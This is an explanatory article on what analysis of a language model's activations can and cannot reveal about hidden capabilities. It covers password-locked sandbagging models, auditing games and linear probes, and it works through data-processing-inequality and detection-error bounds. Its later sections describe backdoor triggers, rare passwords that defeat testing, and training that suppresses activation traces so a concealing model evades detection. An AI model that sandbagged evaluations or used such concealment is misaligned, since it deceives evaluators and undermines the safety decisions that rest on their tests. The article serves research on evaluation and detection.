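# Limits on what analysis of a model's activations can reveal about its hidden capabilities

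## What is a hidden capability, and how can an evaluator look for one?

A hidden capability is something a language model can do but does not do when someone tests it. Developers and government institutes test models before release, partly to find out whether a model could help a user break into computers or make a weapon, but a test score reflects only what the model did under that test's conditions. An evaluator who suspects a hidden capability can study the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computed during the test, or can change the conditions and test again. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits what studying the activations can reveal.

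It is hard to tell from a model's test score whether it is hiding a capability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team of researchers prepare a set of models and a second team work out which of them were underperforming. On Intercode CTF, a collection of hacking puzzles in which the model must find a hidden string of text, a model code-named Beren scored 29% and one code-named Davor scored 27%. The first team had trained Beren to do badly unless a certain sentence appeared in its instructions, and with that sentence in place it scored 46%. Davor was an ordinary model that the team had not altered.

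Reading a model's answers may not reveal a hidden capability. For a later round, the first team built a model called Cedar, which imitates a smaller and weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unless it receives a password. One question asked how many musical instruments were in a list that also included a couch and four chairs. The list had five trombones, which brought the correct total to 11, and Cedar gave that answer when it had the password. Without the password, it numbered eight entries and answered 8, counting the trombones once and including the chairs, which it had just said were not an instrument. The small model numbered nine entries, including the couch and chairs, and answered 6. Both wrong answers look like the mistakes of a model that can't count the trombones, even though Cedar can.

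### Capability, hidden capability and sandbagging

A capability is what a model can do on a stated task, with stated help, when nothing makes it hold back. Harding and Sharadin defend a similar idea in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024): a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They treat the model itself as only a mathematical function that turns a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a score for each possible next token. The rule for picking a token, the standing instructions and the tools are all part of the background conditions. "Beren can solve 46% of these puzzles" is therefore shorthand for a claim that also names the prompt and the tools.

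An evaluator has to limit how much help a model gets, because enough help supplies the capability being tested. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give the example of translating single words from French. They consider it fair to prompt the model to act as a professional translator, but not to include a French–English dictionary in the prompt. They say a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across representative inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. This excludes capabilities that only further training would bring out. The definition above includes them, as long as the evaluator states how much training is allowed, because anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) can train it further.

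A hidden capability is one that does not show in a model's ordinary test performance, whatever the cause. Greenblatt and colleagues stress that it is always hidden from somebody. For example, the people who chose Beren's password could see abilities that its evaluators could not.

Sandbagging is a narrower term for when a language model deliberately performs below its capability on an evaluation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an early demonstration in which researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might reveal dangerous information. The intent may belong to the person who wrote the prompt or chose the training, rather than to the model, but the evaluator faces much the same problem either way. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous capability to avoid restrictions from withholding effort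 on safety work, such as security review, where the overseer usually has no correct answers to check against.

A concealing model fails a test because it holds back, while an incapable model fails the same test because it lacks the capability.

### Why a model scores low

People worry most about models that underperform deliberately. A developer might train a model to fail an auditor's tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. A user might put an instruction to underperform in the prompt. A model might also come to underperform without being asked, to avoid the restrictions that high scores lead to.

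A bad test is a more ordinary explanation. Agents run inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) observes that published scores mix what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists problems that affect single questions: unstable generation, ambiguous wording and errors in parsing the answer. Davor kept leaving off the closing curly bracket when it submitted its solutions, so even its 27% is not a clean measure of inability.

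Refusals also lower scores, because companies train models to decline harmful requests and a declined question earns no marks. An evaluator can easily spot an open refusal in a transcript and discount it. But Taylor and colleagues warn that if a developer trains away only explicit refusals, the model could appear to comply while giving poor answers without saying so.

Incomplete unlearning can also leave a capability hidden. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as knowledge of dangerous biology. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) grade unlearning methods on how close accuracy on the target subject falls to guessing and how little the model's other abilities suffer. A method could score perfectly either by erasing the knowledge or by blocking the model's usual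 route to it. Retraining the model does not always show which happened, because if the right answers come back, the new training may have uncovered the old knowledge or taught it again.

Finally, the capability may really be absent. This is the hardest of the five to establish, because a prompt that nobody has tried might produce a better result. Evaluators can't try every prompt. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Tests that vary only the input can therefore establish only a lower bound on what a model can do.

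Sandbagging, a bad test, refusal and incomplete unlearning all leave the capability in place, and it counts as hidden in each case. They can occur together, so an evaluator who finds a badly written prompt has not ruled out sandbagging.

### Activations, probes and readouts

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer the network looks at the vector for the current token and the vectors for the tokens before it, computes an adjustment, and adds it on. For token $t$ at layer $\ell$,

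$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + f_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where $f_\ell$ stands for the computation that the weights of that layer define. After the last layer the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, appends it to the text, and the process starts again for the next token.

The vectors $h$ are the activations. Llama-3.3-70B, the network from which the researchers made both Beren and Cedar, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so it produces about 655,000 numbers for each token. A reader of the transcript sees only the token, which is a word or part of one. Evaluators examine the activations because a network might compute the right answer but write a wrong one. The AI Security Institute's *Why we're working on white box control* explains that the Institute looks inside models because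 sandbagging may be indistinguishable from honest mistakes in the text, even when the model writes out its reasoning.

The standard tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that someone trains to predict a property from activations. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

To fit $w$ and $b$, the researcher needs examples with known labels. For instance, the team judging the models in the auditing exercise told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, then added a true or false statement. They recorded the activations and trained a probe to distinguish the two conditions. They could then run the probe on activations from the real tests and check whether its output indicated dishonesty.

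A readout is any function applied to recorded activations. A probe is one kind of readout, but a readout can be far more complex than a weighted sum. Other readouts include a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a vector as a combination of a few components that are easier to interpret, and a second language model that takes in the activations and describes them in English.

This kind of analysis is *post-hoc*, meaning that the evaluator studies activations recorded while the finished model was being tested. Using a bigger probe or spending another month on the analysis doesn't change the recorded data. The data contains what the network computed for the test inputs, and it reveals what the network would have computed for a different prompt only to the extent that this left some trace in the recorded run.

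### Looking again under different conditions

In elicitation, the evaluator changes the model's prompt, activations, weights or training to bring out the capability, then runs the model again to get new answers and activations. The choice between analysing existing activations further and using elicitation is like a cardiologist's choice between studying a resting heart trace for longer and putting the patient on a treadmill.

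The common term "white box" covers both readout and elicitation. The AI Security Institute describes white box methods as involving observing or modifying a model's internal activations. Observing them, for example by reading a vector after the run, is a readout, while modifying them mid-run so that the later layers compute something else is elicitation, even though both procedures handle activations and may use the same mathematics. An evaluator can also combine the two by rewriting the prompt and running the model to elicit a new record, then applying a probe as a readout to interpret it.

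An evaluator may be trying to do detection or elicitation. Detection means deciding whether a model is concealing a capability or lacks it, and the evaluator can err by missing a concealing model or by accusing an incapable one. Elicitation means only finding out what the model can do. Suppose a little extra training lifts a model's hacking score from 30% to 55%. The evaluator now has the figure needed for a decision about safeguards, but still doesn't know whether the model had been sandbagging, since an honest model that started with a poor prompt might have gained as much. If a probe had instead correctly flagged the model as sandbagging, the evaluator would know that 30% is too low, but not what the true figure is.

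### Models with a known right answer

To find out whether any of these methods works, researchers need cases in which they already know the truth. Ordinary models rarely supply them because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, sandbagging is a shortfall measured against a capability that may be unknown. Researchers therefore train models to have a particular property, so that they know the right answer when they test a method. These models are called model organisms, a term borrowed from biology.

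For hidden capabilities the usual organism is the password-locked model, which performs well only when a set string is in the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues build one from a strong model and a weak one. They collect prompts $x$ and pair each with an answer from the weak model; they then put the password $p$ around prompts of the same kind and pair those with answers from the strong model. The training set is the union of the two:

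$$D = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(p + x + p,\; y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}.$$

A model that learns this set well imitates the weak model by default and keeps the strong model's abilities for whoever has the password.

The details vary with what the builders want to hide. Beren's password was an ordinary English sentence, and some of its weak-model examples contained decoy phrases so that only the real password would work. Another model, Oak, did badly on hacking puzzles when its tool description was indented by the usual four spaces, and recovered when it was indented by two. Imitating a real weak model matters because it produces real errors. An earlier organism, Tarun, learned instead from the output of a model told to make plausible mistakes, and it did things like rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two.

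The password also lets the builders show that a sandbagging model has the ability it hides. Taylor and colleagues required that the password raise the model's score on at least one test by a statistically significant margin of at least 10 percentage points, and that it contain no hint about how to solve the task. They had no reliable way to confirm that a model had truly lost an ability, so they required every benign model to score no more than five points below the model they had made it from.

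Model organisms of this kind are stand-ins for models that reason their way to underperforming. A password-locked model underperforms because it was trained to follow a rule that is now encoded in its weights, and it may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms through reasoning.

### What hangs on the answer

Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. An evaluator who mistakes a concealing model for an incapable one may clear it for release with too few safeguards, and neither users nor outside inspectors will know. If the evaluator makes the opposite mistake, a harmless model goes unreleased or carries restrictions it does not need, and evaluators spend time on it unnecessarily. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, commits signatories to a full risk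 assessment before they place a model on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code's appendix on evaluations requires methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The examples in that summary include more computing time, better scaffolds and tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning, all of which change the conditions of the test, and none is a readout of the model's activations.

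## What does the data processing inequality say about telling two sets of activations apart?

The data processing inequality implies that no readout can make two populations of activations easier to tell apart than they already are. Suppose the activations of models that conceal a capability and models that lack it overlap so heavily that the best possible judge of the raw activations would misclassify them 40% of the time. A judge who sees only a probe's output, or only a second model's description of the activations, will also be wrong at least 40% of the time. This limit applies to future readouts too, because it depends on the two populations and not on the method.

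### How far apart two populations are

Suppose we pick a concealing model at random, run it on a random prompt and record its activations, $x$. The probability distribution $P$ describes how likely each possible recording is, and $Q$ does the same for incapable models. We call each distribution a population. The evaluator has one recording and wants to know which population it came from.

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart $P$ and $Q$ are. An event is any yes-or-no fact about the recording, such as whether a certain number at layer 40 is above 2. TV is the largest difference in probability that the two populations give to any one event:

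$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,\big[P(A)-Q(A)\big]=\int_{p>q}\big(p(x)-q(x)\big)\,dx=\tfrac12\int\big|p(x)-q(x)\big|\,dx,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probability densities. The event with the largest difference contains exactly the recordings that are likelier under $P$, since adding any other recording would shrink the difference. The factor of one half appears because both densities add up to 1, so whatever $P$ has in surplus over $Q$ in some places it must lack in others.

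For a small example, suppose the recording is a single number that can only be low, middle or high.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing models | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Incapable models | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Only "high" is more likely among the concealing models, so TV is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. TV would be 0 if the two rows were identical and 1 if no value had a nonzero probability in both.

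### The inequality and its proof

A readout may use random numbers, so the same activations can give different outputs. Write $K(B\mid x)$ for the probability that the readout's output lands in the set $B$ when the activations are $x$. For an ordinary probe, which always gives the same output for the same input, this probability is 0 or 1. Feeding the readout with recordings from $P$ produces a population of outputs, $KP$, and feeding it with recordings from $Q$ produces $KQ$. The data processing inequality for TV is

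$$\mathrm{TV}(KP,KQ)\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The proof takes one line. For any set of outputs $B$,

$$KP(B)-KQ(B)=\int K(B\mid x)\,\big(p(x)-q(x)\big)\,dx\;\le\int_{p>q}\big(p(x)-q(x)\big)\,dx=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality holds because $K(B\mid x)$ lies between 0 and 1, so the integral is largest when $K(B\mid x)$ equals 1 wherever $p$ exceeds $q$ and 0 everywhere else. This is true for every $B$, including the one that gives the largest difference, and that largest difference is $\mathrm{TV}(KP,KQ)$.

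In the small example, a readout that reports only whether the number is high keeps the full distance of 0.3. One that reports only whether it is low reports "low" for 20% of the first set and 40% of the second, a distance of 0.2. If a readout reports whether the number is high but gives the wrong answer at random one time in ten, it reports "high" for 50% of the first set and 26% of the second, a distance of 0.24.

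Liese, in *φ-Divergences, Sufficiency, Bayes Sufficiency, and Deficiency*, derives the inequality from decision rules. Applying a readout and then judging its output is one way of judging the raw activations, so the best rule for the raw activations does at least as well as the best rule for the readout's output. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove the same inequality for a family of distances between distributions that includes TV. The result is standard, and Luccioli, in *Formalizing information theory in Lean 4*, worked on writing it in a form that a computer can check.

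The proof requires only that the same $K$ apply to both populations. A researcher can use a readout of any size and train it on a million other models, but the readout's information about which kind of model it is being applied to must come only from $x$. The inequality for $x$ does not cover a method that also uses the developer's training notes or runs the model again on a new prompt, because that method uses information beyond $x$.

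### The lowest possible error

A detector is a readout with two outputs, "concealing" and "incapable". Let $A$ be the set of recordings that it labels concealing. It misses a concealing model with probability $1-P(A)$ and wrongly accuses an incapable one with probability $Q(A)$. If the two kinds are equally common, its average error is

$$\tfrac12\big(1-P(A)\big)+\tfrac12\,Q(A)=\tfrac12\Big(1-\big[P(A)-Q(A)\big]\Big)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}.$$

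Polyanskiy and Wu show that a detector reaches this minimum if it labels a model "concealing" exactly when $p(x)>q(x)$. In the small example, this detector flags every high number. It misses half of the concealing models and wrongly flags a fifth of the incapable ones, so its average error is 35%, which is (1 − 0.3)/2.

Concealing models may be much rarer than incapable ones, which changes the best rule. If a fraction $\pi$ of models are concealing, the lowest possible error rate is the integral of the smaller of $\pi p(x)$ and $(1-\pi)q(x)$. Suppose one model in 20 is concealing. Even a model with a high number is then more than seven times as likely to be incapable as concealing, so the rule with the fewest errors flags no models. Its error rate is only 5%, but it misses every concealing model. An evaluator who cares more about misses than false alarms would weight the two errors differently,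 but would still face the same poor trade-offs between them.

### The bound on the area under the ROC curve

Most detectors produce a score, and the evaluator flags models that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more concealing models but also flags more incapable ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with the false positive rate $x$ on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate $y$ on the vertical axis. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random concealing model scores higher than a random incapable one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

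TV limits this area as well. At any threshold, $y-x$ is a difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to one event, so it cannot exceed TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this fact to bound the area for software that tries to recognise machine-written text, and noted that the bound holds for any two distributions. Writing $v$ for TV, and following the steps in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023),

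$$\text{area}\;\le\int_0^1\min(x+v,\,1)\,dx=\int_0^{1-v}(x+v)\,dx+\int_{1-v}^1 dx=\frac12+v-\frac{v^2}{2}.$$

The best detector usually falls short of this bound. To reach it, a detector's curve would have to follow the line $y=x+v$ until it hit the top of the plot, but for most pairs of populations even the best curve touches that line at only one threshold. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, overstate the result when they say that the best detector attains the bound for any two distributions. It does attain the bound for specially built pairs. For example, if one population's readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other's from 0.2 to 1.2, TV is 0.2 and the area under the best detector's curve is 0.68, which equals the bound.

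### A worked example

Suppose each recording is reduced to one number that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for incapable models and 0.5 for concealing ones. The two curves cross at the midpoint, 0.25, so the best detector labels anything above it "concealing". A concealing model scores above the midpoint 59.9% of the time and an incapable one 40.1% of the time. TV is the difference between these rates, about 0.197, so the lowest possible error is (1 − 0.197)/2, or about 40%. The area under the best ROC curve is about 0.64, compared with the upper bound of 0.68.

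Repeated readings make the two populations easier to tell apart. Suppose an evaluator has 100 independent readings, all from the same unknown population. Polyanskiy and Wu show that, for normal readings, the average contains all the information the readings hold about which population they came from. The two possible means are still 0.5 apart, but averaging shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, so the means are now five standard deviations apart. TV rises to about 0.988 and the lowest possible error falls to about 0.6%. The data processing inequality still holds, but it now applies to the whole set of 100 readings, so no readout can exceed that set's TV.

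A readout that keeps only which side of the midpoint each reading fell on does as well as the best detector when there is one reading, because that detector also uses only the side. It does worse than the best detector when there are more readings.

| Independent readings | Lowest error, full readings | Lowest error, side of midpoint only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| 10 | 21.5% | 26.9% |
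| 100 | 0.6% | 2.3% |

The simplified readout loses information because it ignores how strong each reading is. A reading two units above the midpoint favours "concealing" by odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a reading 0.1 above it by only 1.05 to 1. The simplified readout assigns both the same odds, about 1.5 to 1. One hundred simplified readings provide about as much evidence as 64 full ones.

TV for a single reading does not determine how fast the error falls as readings accumulate. Suppose $P$ and $Q$ are identical except that 1% of the readings in $P$ are of a kind that never occurs in $Q$, so that TV is 0.01. The chance that 100 independent readings include at least one of these is 63%, which makes TV 0.63 and the lowest possible error 18%. For two normal populations with the same single-reading TV, 100 readings would raise TV to only about 0.10, for an error of 45%. Srivastava (2026), in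 *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that TV can never grow faster than in the first case, because TV for $n$ independent readings is at most $1-(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q))^n$. For any two fixed populations that differ at all, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows.

### The inequality in bits, and readouts that lose nothing

The more familiar form of the theorem uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $\theta$ stand for the kind of model, $X$ for its recorded activations and $Y$ for the readout's output. Since $Y$ depends on $\theta$ only through $X$,

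$$I(\theta;Y)\le I(\theta;X).$$

If the two kinds of model are equally common, identifying a model's kind takes 1 bit of information. In the normal example, a single reading provides about 0.044 bits on average. Recording only which side of the midpoint the reading falls on reduces this mutual information to about 0.028 bits but leaves TV unchanged.

The two sides of the inequality are equal exactly when the readout $Y$ is a *sufficient statistic*, which means that given $Y$, the rest of $X$ has the same distribution for both kinds of model and so doesn't help tell them apart. The average of the 100 normal readings is sufficient. Someone who knew only the average could simulate a set of readings with that average, without knowing which kind of model it came from, and the simulated set would be as useful as the real one for telling the two kinds apart. The side of the midpoint is not sufficient,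 because the distance from the midpoint is also evidence.

Liese explains how an insufficient readout can still leave TV unchanged. TV reflects only the best decision when the two kinds of model are equally common, while a sufficient readout has to preserve the best decision for every possible mix. In the normal example, suppose 40% of models are concealing. The best rule for the full reading is then wrong 37.2% of the time. Knowing only which side of the midpoint the reading falls on no longer helps, because an evaluator who relies on it is wrong slightly more often than the 40% error rate from calling every model incapable.

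For any $P$ and $Q$, the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is a sufficient readout, so in principle this single number could replace the hundreds of thousands that a large model computes for each token without making $P$ and $Q$ any harder to tell apart. But computing it would require knowing both densities.

### A hundred prompts to one model are not a hundred models

The fall from 40% error to 0.6% depends on the readings being independent. Chakraborty and colleagues apply similar reasoning to social media. One post may reveal little about whether a person or a machine wrote it, but a long series from the same account can be enough to tell. Their basic calculation treats the posts as independent draws from one population. An evaluator who sends 100 prompts to one model does not get 100 independent draws from the population of concealing models, because all 100 recordings share that model's quirks.

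Suppose the means in the normal example are still 0.5 apart and the total variance is still 1, but half of the variance comes from differences between models of the same kind and half from differences between prompts. Averaging over 100 prompts removes nearly all of the variation between prompts but none of the variation between models. The lowest possible error falls from 40% to about 36%, and a million more prompts would not lower it noticeably. To reach 0.6%, the evaluator would need readings from 100 separately drawn models all known to be of the same kind, but usually has only one model to judge.

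What the bound measures therefore depends on the choice of populations. Take Beren, the password-locked model that hid its skill at hacking puzzles, and Davor, the ordinary model with a similar score. Their weights differ, so the same prompt will almost certainly produce different activations in the two networks, even if the differences are tiny. TV is then practically 1, and an evaluator with copies of both models could tell them apart with a lookup table. But the table would only distinguish Beren from Davor and would be no help with a third model. For the bound to apply to concealment more generally, $P$ has to cover many concealing models and $Q$ many incapable ones.

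The same problem affects how researchers measure a detector. If a probe is trained on 10,000 prompts to one concealing model and 10,000 to one incapable model, its data include many prompts but only one model of each kind, so it can score perfectly by learning any difference between those two networks. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026), a probe had a perfect ROC area of 1.000 within one training run but scored 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489 on pairs of models from new runs with different random starting points. None of these scores is better than guessing, and the first two are much worse.

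The choice of populations also determines what else differs between them. If every concealing model in a study went through extra training and no incapable one did, TV includes any traces that training leaves. A high TV would then accurately describe those two populations but might have little to do with concealment. Nobody has a list of all the concealing models an evaluator might meet, so any $P$ that a researcher can sample from is a substitute for that full population.

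### A ceiling for one recording, and no detector to reach it

$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ sets an upper limit on how well any analysis of the recorded activations can tell the two sets apart. Layer 40 alone is a function of the full set of activations, so its TV can be lower than the TV for all layers together, and an evaluator who finds little there may do better by recording more layers. The limit does not carry over to new prompts, because what a model computes for one prompt is generally not a function of what it computed for another. *Wide Learning* (Chen, 2026) constructs a deliberately simple case in which two hidden situations give identical answers to every ordinary query. The TV for those answers is 0, so no analysis of them can separate the situations, but one special diagnostic query has a TV of 1 and separates them every time. Elicitation also produces a new recording with its own upper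 limit.

The theorem does not supply a detector that reaches the maximum possible accuracy either. The best possible rule compares $p(x)$ with $q(x)$, and an evaluator with limited data and computing power knows neither. TV is also unknown in practice, but a working detector gives a lower bound on it. If a probe classifies 85% of new examples correctly, with half of each kind, then TV must be at least 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7, up to sampling error. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) develops methods for computing such bounds from a classifier's results.

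A probe's poor accuracy doesn't put an upper bound on the TV. Suppose a recording consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, which always have the same sign in concealing models and opposite signs in incapable ones. A linear probe can be right at most 75% of the time, which would suggest a TV of at least 0.5. The true TV is 1, because multiplying the two numbers gives the right answer every time.

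## When are a concealing model and an incapable one too alike inside to tell apart?

An evaluator can usually tell a given concealing model from a given incapable one easily by their activations, because their weights differ. The total variation distance (TV) is then close to 1 and the lowest possible error close to zero, so the data processing inequality places almost no limit on detection. That limit can matter when the evaluator has to judge a model of unknown kind. Theorems describe two situations in which this task becomes very hard: the test prompts almost never activate the hidden capability, or someone has designed the network to hide it even from people who can read the weights.

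### Telling two networks apart

Researchers already use activations to identify models. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) surveys ways to trace a model's origin, including methods for checking whether a suspect model derives from another one. One method, REEF, compares the geometry of the two models' activations. Another, EasyDetector, trains classifiers on the original model's activations and checks whether they also work on the suspect's. According to the survey, such activation fingerprints can survive changes to the weights.

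Even a small amount of extra training can leave traces that show up on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. Researchers ran each pair on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, and added a multiple of that difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it was writing. One model, fine-tuned on false facts about baking, then responded to a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe. An AI agent that had these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

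### Difference is not concealment

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* trained a probe to distinguish a sandbagging model from its base model, then applied the probe to two harmless models that had been fine-tuned in a similar way but not taught to sandbag. The probe flagged 99.0% of the examples from one and 99.5% from the other, because it had learned to detect fine-tuning.

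The probe described earlier, which was trained with harmless fine-tunes as the comparison, was perfect within one training run but no better than guessing on new ones. When the researchers trained on four runs and tested on a fifth, the probe met their accuracy standard in only one of five such tests. They also made a harmless model that changed the format of its answers in response to the marker that made the other models sandbag. Two of the four probes they tried flagged that model's answers, so those probes were responding to a change in behaviour unrelated to hiding a skill. An adversary can exploit this weakness. Taylor and colleagues report that, in the auditing exercise, the team that built the models gave them behaviours that caused false positives.

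Two populations can overlap heavily even when almost any two models drawn from them are easy to tell apart. Suppose that nearly all the variation in the earlier bell curves, centred on 0 for incapable models and 0.5 for concealing ones, is between models. Each model has a characteristic reading, and its readings vary around that value from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of only 0.001. If we pick one model of each kind at random, there is a 99.7% chance that their characteristic readings are more than 0.006 apart, which makes the TV between those two models greater than 0.99. But if we are given a new model of unknown kind, the lowest possible error is still about 40%, however many prompts we use.

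That 40% is an average over models. An evaluator might instead want a test that works on every model, including one picked by an adversary. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, study when such a test exists. Call the two classes of distributions $\mathcal{P}$ for concealing models and $\mathcal{Q}$ for incapable ones. If all the distributions have densities with respect to a common reference measure, the lowest achievable sum of the two worst-case error rates is

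$$1-\inf_{\mu,\nu}\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all mixtures of distributions in $\mathcal{P}$ and $\nu$ over all mixtures in $\mathcal{Q}$. A mixture describes the readings we would get by first drawing a model from the class with some fixed odds. In the bell-curve example, any characteristic reading that a concealing model can have is also possible for an incapable one. The two classes therefore share mixtures, the smallest TV is 0, and the error rates must add up to at least 1. Calling every model incapable does just as well.

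Without a common reference measure, a TV of 1 does not guarantee a useful test. Larsson and colleagues give an example, restated here in terms of models. Suppose each concealing model always gives the same reading, a number between 0 and 1 that differs from model to model, while incapable models give a new random number every time. We could recognise any one concealing model by checking for its number, but no test based on a single reading works for all of them. Two readings from the same model are enough, because only a concealing model repeats its number.

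### When the test rarely activates the capability

Srivastava considers a model with a hidden switch that is on only for prompts that contain a trigger. On all other prompts, the model's answers have exactly the same distribution as a safe model's. In the case of hidden capabilities, the safe model corresponds to the incapable one, and the trigger is whatever brings out the capability, such as a password.

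The trigger appears in a test prompt with probability at most $\varepsilon$ and in a prompt from real use with probability at least $\delta$. Each answer has a loss between 0 and 1, which measures how harmful it is, and $L$ is the difference in average loss between prompts with and without the trigger. The evaluator draws $m$ test prompts independently, reads the answers and estimates the average loss in real use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

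$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The proof starts with a single test answer, which can differ between the two models only if the prompt contains the trigger, so the TV for one answer is at most $\varepsilon$. For $m$ independent answers, $1-\mathrm{TV}$ is then at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The two models' true average losses in real use differ by at least $\delta L$, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between them is off by at least $\delta L/2$. If the two models are equally likely, the estimate lands on the wrong side with probability at least $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$, because otherwise the evaluator could use it to tell the models apart better than TV allows. Multiplying this minimum probability by the minimum error of $\delta L/2$ gives the bound.

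Suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt in 10,000 but in half of all prompts after release, and that the concealing model's average loss is 0.8 on prompts with the trigger and 0 on the rest. The average loss after release is then 0.4 for the concealing model and 0 for the incapable one. The bound on the expected error is about 0.09 with 1,000 test prompts and 0.005 with 30,000.

The evaluator may simply want to come across the trigger at least once. The probability of missing it in $m$ prompts is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below $\eta$, it is enough to use

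$$m\ge\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

prompts. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and 95% confidence, that is $\ln(20)/0.0001$, or about 30,000. Srivastava describes this number as a requirement, although the proof shows only that it is sufficient. The exact minimum is 29,956, so the difference hardly matters. A password can be much rarer than this. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its password is three random tokens, a random guess is right once in $10^{15}$ tries, and the evaluator would need about $3\times10^{15}$ prompts.

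In the worst case, it doesn't help an evaluator to choose each prompt based on the previous answers. Srivastava constructs models whose trigger prompts are scattered so randomly that each new prompt has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being one, whatever the evaluator has learned so far. After $m$ prompts, the chance of having found a trigger is at most $m\varepsilon$. Real triggers, such as Beren's English sentence, may be easier to guess.

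### Extending the result from answers to activations

Srivastava's lower bound is for an evaluator who sees only the model's answers. To extend it to activations, we would have to assume that on every prompt without the trigger, the concealing model's activations have the same distribution as the incapable model's. The total variation distance for one recording would then be at most $\varepsilon$, and the rest of the proof would still work. Srivastava discusses probes as a way around the limit, but assumes the evaluator already has a probe that detects the hidden switch better than chance and can run it on prompts from real use.

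We can build a network by hand that satisfies the extra assumption. We could take an incapable model and add a component that outputs exactly zero unless a certain rare token appears. Without that token, the component adds nothing to the vectors that pass from layer to layer, so they are identical to the original model's. Someone reading only those vectors could not find the component, though they could find it by reading the weights.

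Trained networks may not satisfy this assumption. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that makes a model change language. In the first 10–20% of the layers, many attention heads (components that move information between tokens) read the trigger and combine it into a signal at the last token. Later layers pass the signal on until it changes the output. The heads that detect the trigger also run when it is absent, so they may leave traces that an ordinary model would not have. The assumption would fail more obviously for a model that works out the right answer but writes a wrong one, since its activations would contain the right answer.

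A concealing model's activations can also differ from a clean model's on prompts without the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. One suspect was a version of Gemma-2 that did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions unless it received a password. Multiple-choice questions without the password produced differences 11 to 13 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. This shows that the sandbagging model differed from a clean one, but a model that really couldn't answer the questions might have stood out just as much.

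Removing these differences can damage the hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues trained another model to quote Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They then added a training penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's on ordinary prompts and on prompts close to the trigger. Without the penalty, the two models differed most on prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter, out of 518 groups of prompts. With the strongest penalty, that group ranked 86th, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of the prompts that should have set it off, down from 100%. The researchers tried this on only one backdoor.

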